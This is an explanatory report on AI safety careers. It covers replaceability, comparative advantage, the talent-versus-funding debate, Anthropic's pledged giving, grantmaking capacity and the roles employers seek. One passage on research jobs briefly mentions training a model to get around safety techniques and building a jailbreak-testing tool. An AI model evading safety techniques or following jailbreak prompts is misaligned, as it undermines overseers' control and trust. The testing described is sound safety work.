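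Todd also observes that two of the corrections partly cancel out. An applicant gets full credit for a job nobody else would have done, but if someone else certainly would have done it, she has freed that person to work elsewhere. In the same conversation, Arden Koehler objects that this person may have nowhere good to go. Todd agrees but adds that they could at least earn to give. The objection is serious in AI safety, where employers turn away most applicants and a displaced junior researcher may well leave the field.

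The effect of taking a job also depends on who would otherwise have had it. If that person shares the applicant's goals, they can pursue them in another job. There is no such benefit in displacing someone who doesn't care about the problem, but the applicant may do the job very differently from how that person would have. An academic or journalist, for example, has some choice of subject and could spend years on questions the other person would have ignored.

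### Comparative advantage

When several people with the same goal are choosing between several jobs, they can compare the possible ways of dividing the jobs among them instead of tracing who would replace whom. Suppose an organisation needs one researcher and one operations manager, and Alice and Bob are available.

| | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 8 |
| Bob | 6 | 2 |

Alice is better than Bob at both jobs, and she is best at research. But if she does research, Bob has to do operations and the total is 12. If they swap, Alice loses 2 and Bob gains 4, so the total is 14. Alice has a comparative advantage in operations, meaning that she gives up less than Bob does by taking that job.

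This only works because the organisation needs one person in each job. If it could use two researchers and do without a manager, both people should do research, for a total of 16. Comparative advantage matters when a second person in the same role adds much less than the first, or when each role depends on the other. For instance, if the value of the organisation's work is research multiplied by operations, the total is 48 with Alice in operations, 20 with her in research, and zero with two researchers and no manager.

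Todd once faced such a choice himself, when he and a colleague called Matt were both considering whether to run 80,000 Hours or earn money to fund it. Without Matt to consider, Todd might have done more good by earning. But they judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the better earner, so Todd took the job.

They could make the comparison because there were only two of them and they knew each other. In a larger group, Alice may not know that Bob exists, or what he wants. If Bob has already decided on operations, Alice should do research. If she chose operations too, because it is her comparative advantage, she would duplicate his work and leave the research undone, for a total of 8. And if Bob's true score in operations is 5 rather than 2, the original arrangement was better, with a total of 15, but few employers could tell a 2 from a 5 using a CV and an interview.

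Status can also discourage people from switching. If researchers get more respect than managers, Alice loses respect by switching, while the benefit goes to a cause she shares with everyone else. She may also be miserable in operations, and if that lowers her score to 5, the switch was a mistake.

People also often compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the effective altruism forum, warns that they look at their friends, who tend to have similar skills. A good mathematician surrounded by better ones may wrongly conclude that mathematics is not her comparative advantage. Another forum post, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, says the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. That seems a fair warning to someone choosing alone, but a team dividing up work has most of the information it needs.

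### A community as a portfolio

Members of a community can apply the same reasoning to whole problems. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this the portfolio approach. Members first list the best opportunities open to the community, then work out the ideal spread of people across them. Each person then looks for a move that would bring the community closer to that spread. The alternative, "single-player" thinking, is to choose the best remaining option on the assumption that nobody else will react.

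Altruists who choose careers without coordinating can all end up worse off. If everyone ranks AI alignment first and goes into it, people will keep joining even when one more person would do more good working on pandemics. If everyone looks for a job that no other altruist would take, they will avoid many of the best jobs, since other altruists want those too. People who try to keep their options open also leave the community short of specialists. 80,000 Hours admits that it contributed to this shortage by recommending "flexible career capital", which led people into consulting and software engineering.

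Greg Lewis is one example of someone who specialised. He trained as a doctor, which was unusual among researchers in effective altruism, and went into research on biological risks partly because few others were as well placed to do it.

80,000 Hours suggests that a community whose members agree completely on priorities should put roughly 40% of its people into the most effective area and 23% into the next one or two. Another 12% would research which problems matter most, 15% would explore neglected areas that might turn out to be important, and 10% would work where success is likely. It says any of these figures could change by ten percentage points or more. They are based on judgement, and nobody has tested whether a community that followed them would do better.

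Members who favor different causes can also trade places. In *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, Allison cares most about farm animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, while Bettina cares most about AI but has trained in economics and campaigned for animals. Each might do more for the other's cause than for her own, so both causes would gain if they swapped. According to the post, people rarely do this. Each would have to trust the other not to change her mind, and stay motivated for years in a job she didn't think was the most important.

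Shortages also change. One commenter on the post recalls that operations staff were in demand at the time, AI strategy researchers before that, and web developers earlier still. Another imagines someone better suited to research who takes an operations job because the need is greater. A few years later, better operations managers join the movement, but by then the first person finds it hard to return to research. The risk is greatest for people who need years of training, since the shortage may end before they finish.

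People who think as a community should also share out credit differently. Suppose one charity's research and another's publicity together raise $10, and neither could have raised anything alone. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of $10. If donors give each charity $6 because of that claim, they will spend $12 to raise $10. In such cases 80,000 Hours recommends assessing the two charities together. Likewise, if a mentor, a fellowship and a funder were all essential to one AI safety researcher's success, adding up their separate claims would count the researcher three times.

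Some critics of effective altruism say that it considers only individuals and neglects groups. In a talk also called *Doing good together*, Greaves replies that individuals can see the value of coordinating without treating the group as an agent in its own right. On this view, when Alice works out the consequences of her choice, she needs only to take account of how Bob will respond.

### Personal fit

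The usual advice is still to do what one is good at. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as a person's chance of succeeding in a job compared with the average. An older 80,000 Hours article, *Personal fit*, says it is often the most important factor once someone has found a few promising paths. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit* that the largest impact usually comes from people who are the best at what they do, partly because they notice things that others in their position would miss.

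Personal fit and comparative advantage can point to different jobs, as they did for Alice. 80,000 Hours recommends that people start with the job where they would do the most good if nobody else reacted, then adjust for other people where there is good evidence about them. The starting choice depends on fit and on how useful the role is. This approach makes sense because people can learn about their own abilities much more easily than about everyone else's plans. Someone with excellent fit is also less replaceable, since the runner-up is likely to be further behind.

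How far the runner-up falls behind the best candidate depends on how widely performance varies. In *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours simulated applicant pools of different sizes. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply, and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, where a few people are many times better than the rest, the gap can grow as more people apply, which makes the best candidate harder to replace.

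Even if performance is very unequal, the runner-up may be quite good. Suppose someone who just makes the top 1% produces ten times as much as the median person. If performance is log-normally distributed, the best of several hundred applicants would typically be only about a third better than the second, and would be twice as good in roughly one hiring round in ten. Employers' estimates are similar. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, respondents on average valued getting their first choice over their second at about a third of the value of filling the post at all.

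Nobody knows which distribution of output fits AI safety. Wiblin cites evidence that output is roughly normal even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspects that it varies much more in research. Citation counts support this, though they probably exaggerate the differences between researchers. Hopeless candidates tend not to apply, and outstanding ones apply for more senior posts, which narrows the gap at the top. In Wiblin's log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, so someone who gets the last of ten places on a fellowship is highly replaceable.

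Employers also make mistakes in identifying the best candidate. When Wiblin added these errors to his model, the advantage of the top choice shrank. A commenter on Ball's post compared hiring with the SAT, the American university admissions test. The SAT has many carefully designed questions, but its margin of error is still some 40 points on a 600-point scale, which is too large to pick out the single best student in a good group. Most hiring rounds have fewer questions and more subjective marking.

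If scores in a hiring round have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance (where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none), a candidate who scores 0.3 standard deviations above another has only about a 55% chance of being the better worker. So an offer or a narrow rejection is weak evidence that one candidate is much better than the other. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of recruitment in which even the most skilled employers overlook some excellent candidates, and the people they reject then compete for the next employer's jobs.

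Telling whether someone is suited to research at all is easier than ranking two strong finalists. 80,000 Hours suggests that people start with quick tests of their fit. A person might read about a field for a few hours, talk to people who work in it, and spend one to four weeks on a small project before starting an internship or a degree that could take up to two years.

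## Is the field short of people or of money?

Someone suited to AI safety work still has to choose between doing it and earning money to fund others who do. The choice depends partly on whether the field needs people or money more. Effective altruists have argued about this since at least 2015, while their funding has grown, partly collapsed and grown again.

### The talent-gap argument

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2015, Todd argued that people were scarcer than money. The movement had begun by asking how to spend money well, so it had mostly found problems that money could solve. Todd thought its founders might have found different problems if they had asked what job a talented young person should take. For example, a diplomat can work on relations between the United States and China, which a philanthropist can't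 easily improve with money.

By his definition, a cause has a talent gap if one more paid worker of a certain kind would achieve much more for it than the same salary in cash. There is no gap if an organisation can quickly hire an equally good researcher with $100,000, but there is one if the money sits in the bank for two years while the organisation searches.

AI safety was among Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had added about $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich people who wanted to fund safety researchers but couldn't find enough good ones. He didn't expect higher salaries to help much, because the training took years and few people were interested. He also expected the imbalance to get worse, because Open Philanthropy was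 giving tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away $8 billion, while nothing comparable was about to increase the supply of workers.

Todd acknowledged some advantages of focusing on money. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap. It is also easier to give away 30% of an income than to spend 30% of a working week on a cause. And some funders held back because they doubted that safety research could succeed, and they would keep doubting it until somebody made progress.

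### What was a good hire worth?

Todd's evidence came largely from conversations with people running organisations. 80,000 Hours tried to quantify the claim in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), which surveyed 38 people, mostly senior staff at organisations in the movement. It asked how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for another three years.

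| | Median | Average | Average weighted by size of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1.0 million | $7.6 million | $12.8 million |
| Junior hire | $0.25 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |

One very large answer accounts for much of the senior average. Without it, the plain average falls to $3.6 million and the weighted average to $4.1 million. The median better reflects the typical respondent's view. A tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $500,000 or less, and another tenth at $19 million or more.

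Spread over three years, the medians come to about $333,000 a year for a senior hire and $83,000 for a junior one. Very few people could donate the first amount, but a successful trader or software engineer could donate the second. Taken at face value, the survey results were a strong reason for people who could get senior jobs to prefer direct work, but a much weaker one for junior candidates who could earn a great deal elsewhere.

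80,000 Hours also asked how much more good each organisation could do with twice the money, and with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The averages, weighted by size, were 28% for money and 49% for applicants. This fits the idea that people were scarcer than money, although respondents may have imagined the doubled pool of applicants differently.

Respondents gave different explanations for why employers didn't pay more if good staff were worth so much. One guessed that raising salaries by half would increase hiring by only about 10%, while total costs would rise by 30% because existing staff would need raises too. Another said that qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought there were enough people who could eventually do the work, but that it was hard to train them and come to trust them.

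The dollar figures are easy to misread. Respondents were valuing someone they had already found, trained and learned to trust, whereas the next hire would take a lot of managers' time and might not work out. An organisation with plenty of cash may also put little value on further donations, so it would give up a lot of money to keep one person. Many respondents answered in a hurry, and on one of the harder questions some gave 1/x instead of x. The sample also mixed AI safety groups with charities working on poverty and animals.

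A year later, 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* found that the median value placed on a senior hire had tripled to $3.0 million and the junior median had risen to $450,000, while both averages had fallen. Each question had only about 25 answers, so these changes look more like noise than a real shift in what staff were worth. 80,000 Hours said it had little confidence in the figures and warned readers not to change their plans much because of them.

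### "Talent" was the wrong word

By then many readers had concluded that the movement needed talented people in general, and some had applied for its jobs and been turned down. Late in 2018, 80,000 Hours published a correction, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, in which it accepted part of the blame for the confusion.

Its main point was that fields lack specific skills. AI safety, for instance, needed machine-learning researchers who could open up new lines of work, and operations staff who could run a nonprofit of fewer than 50 people and understood the long-term issues. A shortage of such people is a poor guide to the prospects of a bright graduate without those skills. It may even be a bad sign, since posts are hard to fill when few people can do them. If a typical employer accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, one keen enough to accept three times that share still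 rejects at least 70%.

80,000 Hours also distinguished the value of existing staff from the need for new ones. An organisation might give up a million dollars to keep its head of research and still be right not to advertise for another, because hiring takes up senior people's time and can end in a bad appointment. An organisation can also be short of both money and skills, as a charity may be when its proven programme depends on expensive specialists. Another may have enough money and plenty of applicants, but no manager with time to supervise anyone new.

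The correction kept one precise definition of "talent constrained". An organisation is talent-constrained when a person who could get a reasonably important job there would typically do more for it by accepting than by earning to give. This test is useful for someone with an offer, but it is flawed, as a footnote points out, because the result depends on how much the candidate could earn elsewhere. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each hire would add work worth $200,000 a year. The operating officer could earn enough in business to donate $300,000, while the organiser could donate $20,000. By the definition, only the second organisation is talent-constrained, although both would gain equally from filling their posts.

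In about 2020, a disappointed reader of 80,000 Hours checked the claim against what employers had said about their own hiring. This critic counted an organisation as talent-constrained only if it was actively recruiting and could not find skilled people. By that test, most of the examples failed:

- Open Philanthropy wanted five generalist researchers in 2018, received more than 100 strong applications, interviewed 59 people and filled all five posts.
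- The Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Germany, attracted 66 applicants for two posts in two weeks.
- A co-founder of Rethink Charity said it was turning away strong candidates it would have loved to hire.
- At The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to poverty charities, a member of staff said the obstacle to hiring was money.

The critic found one real shortage in AI policy. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute had written in 2017 that the field needed people who could work out what its main questions were. He thought that until they made progress, even extremely talented people would have trouble contributing in other roles.

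A large number of applications does not prove that the applicants are suitable, and most of these employers did not work mainly on AI. But Open Philanthropy's case is hard to dismiss, because it said it had met several people who might excel there in future and that it couldn't yet absorb all the talent available.

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides used one phrase for two things. 80,000 Hours measured how much a good employee was worth in donations, while the critic measured whether employers could find one. An organisation with money in the bank and one excellent researcher, but nobody free to train another, would value that researcher at a very large sum in donations and still reject good applicants. Some people in the debate proposed calling this a shortage of organisational capacity, which describes it better.

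### From FTX to the Anthropic listing

Todd was right that a lot more money was coming, but it came unevenly. For several years after 2015, no new donor appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, so the number of people had time to catch up. Then investments rose sharply in value in 2020 and 2021. Todd estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, a total that had grown by around 37% a year since 2015. They were giving away only about $420 million a year. At that rate the money would have lasted more than a century, even without investment returns.

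Part of that growth came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent donors. Some of the money that looked committed in 2021 therefore depended on the company surviving. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The staff of its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, resigned and warned that the fund might be unable to honour grants it had already promised. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

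The next windfall also depends on one company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, many of its staff and the company itself have promised to give away stock. The table values each promise at the closing price on 23 November, using figures from company filings and press estimates collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

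| Promise | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has put the shares in, but has given no timetable for grants |
| Staff pledges | $21 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $49 billion | Anthropic adds one or three shares for each share pledged |
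| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders can't sell some shares for up to a year |

The first three rows total $144 billion, nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. They were worth about $156 billion on the day of the listing. The value of the founders' pledge has changed even more. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the seven founders held about $99 billion of stock at the last private valuation, so 80% of it was worth about $79 billion in October. A month later, at the listing price, that 80% was worth $112 billion. In its filing, the company calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

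Charities have received very little of this so far. Even the shares in the Public Benefit Fund belong to a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary. In November, Anthropic separately promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local groups. Anthropic has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI. The payment closest to AI safety is $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes it as policy spending rather than charity.

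Nobody knows how much of the rest will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI. It describes safety research as work Anthropic does mostly in-house. Staff will choose their own causes, and Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that groups working on wild animals and other neglected subjects are preparing for donations. One founder plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children, according to the Treasury Secretary.

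The share of the $144 billion that goes to AI safety matters more than the total. If the field got 5% over ten years, it would receive $720 million a year, probably more than philanthropists give it now. At 0.5%, that would be $72 million a year, which would be useful but wouldn't transform the field.

This money can be taken more seriously than FTX's because, as The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* points out, it is backed by companies with real revenue. But no one has to give it away quickly. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor picks a recipient, and the law sets no deadline for paying it out. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, though he says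 few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Who will give the money away?

Even if the money arrives, somebody has to find good uses for it. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He said they were missing promising opportunities because they lacked time. His former colleague Jake Mendel says that when Coefficient Giving isn't doing something people wish it would, the most likely reason is that nobody there has had time to think about it.

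If 45 grantmakers distribute $300 million a year, or about $6.7 million each, distributing an extra $720 million a year at the same rate would require more than 100 new grantmakers. The number would be lower if they made bigger grants, since a $10 million grant doesn't take ten times as much work as a $1 million one. But bigger grants tend to favour organisations that are already large, and a new group of three people can't sensibly spend $10 million.

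Teams can grow fairly quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period. It is unclear how long they could keep up that pace without making worse decisions.

The field also depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of its philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving avoids whole categories of project because of constraints on its own position, and a group in one of those categories may have few other places to apply, however good its work. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to grow but says he doesn't expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". It also funds work on many other problems, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly funds global health, to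 $1 billion.

### Should junior people make grants?

A grantmaker needs to know the field well enough to spot mistakes in a proposal, and to know enough people in it to find out whether an applicant is any good. They also need a view on which kinds of work would reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests becoming an expert in a field first, perhaps by doing technical research and then managing people at an AI company. Probably Good, another careers charity, also treats grantmaking as a later step in a career.

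Some grantmakers start early in their careers. Hazell has said that Coefficient Giving was his first proper full-time job in AI safety after graduate school. Mendel argues that even junior staff can help, because Coefficient Giving's strategy for technical grants is still underdeveloped.

Critics have objected most strongly in policy, where they say people with little advocacy experience are deciding which advocates get paid. One grantmaker, who also started young, gave three replies. A senior person who moves into grantmaking leaves other important work undone. Experienced outsiders often don't share the funder's priorities, and it is easier to teach a committed junior the job than to change a veteran's goals. Advocates also learn less from experience than people think, because they rarely find out which of their efforts worked.

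The first reply is convincing as long as senior people are scarce. The last reply creates a problem for grantmakers too, because if experienced advocates can't tell what works, a junior grantmaker reading their reports probably can't either. An experienced campaigner in the same job might still know which officials matter and notice when an applicant exaggerates their access. Comparing the results of grants chosen by junior and senior staff would help, but no such comparison appears to be public.

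### Earning to give or direct work in late 2026

For people who can get a job that needs rare skills, the argument for direct work has become stronger since 2015. A grantmaker who distributes $6.7 million a year and chooses 5% better than whoever would otherwise have had the job adds as much as a donation of about $333,000 a year, which happens to match the yearly value of a senior hire in the 2017 survey. Few people could donate that much. The 5% is only an illustration, and someone with worse judgement than the next candidate would do harm.

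New donors also have more competition. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its giving programme. If they made all the staff pledges, the average pledge is about $8 million at the late-November share price, before the company's match. A software engineer elsewhere who gives $50,000 a year would take 160 years to give as much.

The engineer's $50,000 is still useful because it can pay for a project this winter, while most Anthropic staff can't yet give away the bulk of their shares. In 2017, the median organisation in the 80,000 Hours survey valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. An independent donor can also support work that Coefficient Giving avoids, or groups that criticise Anthropic and would rather not depend on its shareholders. Donors can pay for political campaigns too, whereas Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

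Earning to give also remains a reasonable choice for people whose skills don't match what employers need. 80,000 Hours still recommended it to them in 2018, but said it should rarely be the first choice for someone who could fill one of the scarce roles. Earning to give is more attractive to people who put global health first, because money can still buy a great deal in that field.

The timing of earning to give is least favourable for students. An established engineer can donate before the new money arrives, but a student who goes into finance to donate will make most of their donations in the 2030s, when the field may have far more money than it can spend well. But if Anthropic's shares collapse or its founders change their minds, those donations could be badly needed, as they would have been after FTX failed.

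## Which researchers, engineers and policy specialists are wanted?

The case for working in AI safety rather than funding it is strongest for people who can do jobs that employers struggle to fill. Evidence on which jobs these are comes from interviews with employers, a survey of organisation leaders, and job adverts. These sources are consistent on policy experience but conflict on security specialists.

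### What the jobs involve

Safety researchers decide what to find out about AI systems, design the experiments and interpret the results. One project listed in Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job paying $315,000 to $340,000, is to test the company's safety techniques by training a language model to get around them. A technique that the model can't get around is more likely to work on a model that has picked up bad aims by accident.

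Research engineers build the software that experiments need. One task in the same advert is to make a tool for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Language models write these jailbreaks, so there may be thousands, and the tool has to show quickly which ones work. Anthropic uses a single advert for scientists and engineers because the jobs overlap so much. They differ mostly in emphasis. Engineers have to be excellent programmers, while people who lead research need more theory and better "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running.

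AI companies also employ engineers to build safety measures into their products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can make it worse at writing code or following instructions, and the engineer has to prevent that. Outsiders can't practise this work, so companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ.

Research managers help researchers plan and finish their projects. In *About my Job*, someone who was a research manager at MATS in London in 2025 describes meeting each fellow for half an hour a week to go through results, plan the next experiment and set goals. Follow-up, such as commenting on a draft paper, took about another hour per fellow. A separate mentor gave most of the technical direction. The manager had to make an effort to criticise plans, because a fellow who gets only encouragement early on may spend weeks on experiments that reveal nothing.

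The same manager had studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years in technology jobs in finance. MATS managers sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. This manager gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. Other managers divide the points very differently. According to MATS's job advert, *Research Manager*, the job can also include joining a research team in a supporting role.

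Security specialists worry most about the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. At Anthropic, a detection and response engineer leads the response to security incidents, whether caused by an outside hacker or an employee. Another post there involves hardening the computer clusters that hold the weights. Governments also hire security specialists. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a job for a cyber offence specialist at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, paying up to $187,093.

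This work still resembles ordinary information security. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* says that security experts can learn what they need to know about AI much more easily than other people can learn security. Some employers want a lot of experience. Anthropic looks for at least five years of hands-on work for one post tracking hostile hacking groups.

Policy specialists often turn research papers into short memos that officials can act on. They also respond to public consultations, build relationships with officials, and attend many meetings.

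### Does a doctorate still matter?

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, which is probably most useful as practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. Professors need a doctorate too, but most jobs in the field don't require one, and Anthropic tells applicants for its alignment post that they need no formal credentials.

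Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that about 15% of MATS fellows have a doctorate, 20% have no bachelor's degree, and the median fellow is 27. He also said that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those who have less.

Some employers have said what they accept as proof of ability. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. Both tests predate AI agents that can build whole features on their own, so passing them is now weaker evidence of skill. For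 theoretical research, the Alignment Research Center said in 2023 it was open to people with no research background, though theoretical jobs are few and many people in them have doctorates.

Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives to a PhD are usually much worse at training research leads. He thinks many complaints about doctorates apply to any open-ended research. The opposing post, *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, argues that machine learning employers care about good work rather than degrees, that a supervisor may know little about a student's topic, and that three to seven years is a long time if advanced AI is close.

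The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Gleave says that a doctorate is not the best preparation for most roles, and that someone who wants to be a strong contributor to experiments should join a great team as an engineer. The posts differ mainly over future research leads. The large share of leads with doctorates doesn't settle that question, because people who want to lead research are more likely to start a doctorate.

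### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS has studied employers' needs in more detail than anyone else. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. The interviewees, who were all promised anonymity, included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The report summarises what the team took to be the consensus but gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether five people or 25 held a given view.

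The team originally wanted to check a common claim that the field is mainly short of research leaders. It found this only partly true, mostly at mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research insight. It divided research staff into three types:

- Connectors start new research directions, by linking theories about AI risk to experiments that people can run now. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are examples.
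- Iterators run experiments on existing directions and use each result to choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda are examples.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing and supporting other people. Most of the staff at MATS are amplifiers.

Experienced people often fit more than one type. Employers' preferences depended on their size:

| Employer | Most wanted | Next | Main reason |
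|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | They have a long backlog of experiments |
| Groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | They have more people and projects to manage |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on established directions |

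The last row shows what funders wanted, since independent researchers have no employer. University groups also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than companies or small groups did.

Few organisations wanted to hire connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become one. A small group usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, and a newcomer with different ideas may not help. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" in the field whose ideas weren't very good. But a reader of the study pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious limitation, because connectors often found organisations, and interviews with employers can't cover organisations that don't exist yet. yams and colleagues replied that they had deliberately said little about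 what new organisations would need.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the study undervalued managers and research engineers. The team considered a manager its most important vacancy at the time, and one of its major papers would have been impossible without engineers. MATS replied that research engineers count as iterators, and that one manager lets an organisation hire five to ten more people. If a manager deserves credit for about half of what the team produces, he or she is worth 2.5 to 5 other employees, but the organisation still needs far fewer managers than iterators.

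"Most wanted" can mean the most urgent vacancy or the largest number of vacancies. Many interviewees told yams and colleagues that they wanted something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. With those numbers, a job seeker would have many more chances to be hired as an iterator, but might do more good as an amplifier.

The types also differ in how easily employers can find them outside the field. Amplifiers often come from other industries and know little about AI safety. Iterators may need six months or more of retraining. Connectors are almost impossible to recruit from outside, because they develop their ideas by arguing with other people in the field, often for years. Most interviewees thought the only reliable way to identify a good connector was for several experts to talk to the candidate over a few weeks. Iterators are much easier to recognise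 from a CV and a coding test.

Several growing groups had looked for an amplifier who also had strong research vision, but found that people with such vision tended to be worse at compromise. Since their leaders could already set the research direction, the groups decided to look mainly for people skills.

### What had changed by late 2025?

John Teichman conducted 23 more interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He wrote up the results without naming the interviewees. MATS describes the write-up as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study".

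Iterators were still in the greatest demand, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Companies had also become more selective about iterators, and wanted people with excellent research taste or some of a connector's abilities. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, especially in policy.

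Kidd made a somewhat different forecast in January 2026, that amplifiers would probably be the most wanted type within a year or two. Both forecasts could be right if the field comes to need a few more connectors, each very valuable, and many more amplifiers.

Employers in the second round also highly valued independence, because their senior staff had little time to supervise anyone. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, likewise found that employers most wanted people who could lead work on their own and cared deeply about the risks. The typical engineer it describes can turn a vague request into a working system. BlueDot has an interest in some of its other conclusions, since the same article recommends its own course as the way to show motivation.

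Nobody has systematically checked the 2024 findings against what happened next. When a reader asked how well they had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't expressly assessed this, but that they seemed broadly right. The 2024 study also contains few forecasts to check, because its interviewees disagreed about future needs. Some of the apparent change between the two rounds may reflect who took part. One round had 31 interviewees and the other had 23, so a few different people could alter the consensus.

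### What do leaders report, and what do employers advertise?

In 2025, Todd and Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, employers had most trouble finding:

- good chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI.

80,000 Hours didn't publish how many leaders named each group. The list also doesn't show how many jobs are available. If three organisations each want a Mandarin speaker and can't find one, Mandarin speakers are scarce, but there are only three jobs.

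Job adverts give a better idea of numbers. In 2026, a field-builder analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours labels each posting with the main skills it needs, and many have more than one label. Research skills were needed in 43% of postings, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21%, information security in 19% and management in 14%. Operations skills were needed in 15 to 19%, depending on how one corrects for a change in the labels in 2024.

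| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

More than half of the postings came from employers that the analyst didn't place in any of these groups. The figures for public bodies depend heavily on the UK's AI Security Institute, which accounts for 215 of the 386 postings. A third of its jobs needed software engineering, compared with 12% at other public bodies. Without the institute, the share of public-body jobs needing policy skills rises to about 75%.

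The adverts match the survey on policy experience, which leaders said was hard to find and which was the second most common skill on the board. They also seem consistent with the MATS studies on research staff, though the categories are very different. Roughly one in ten research postings also required management skills, which fits a field that needs many iterators and fewer managers. The true share of managers is probably higher, because organisations often promote their own staff.

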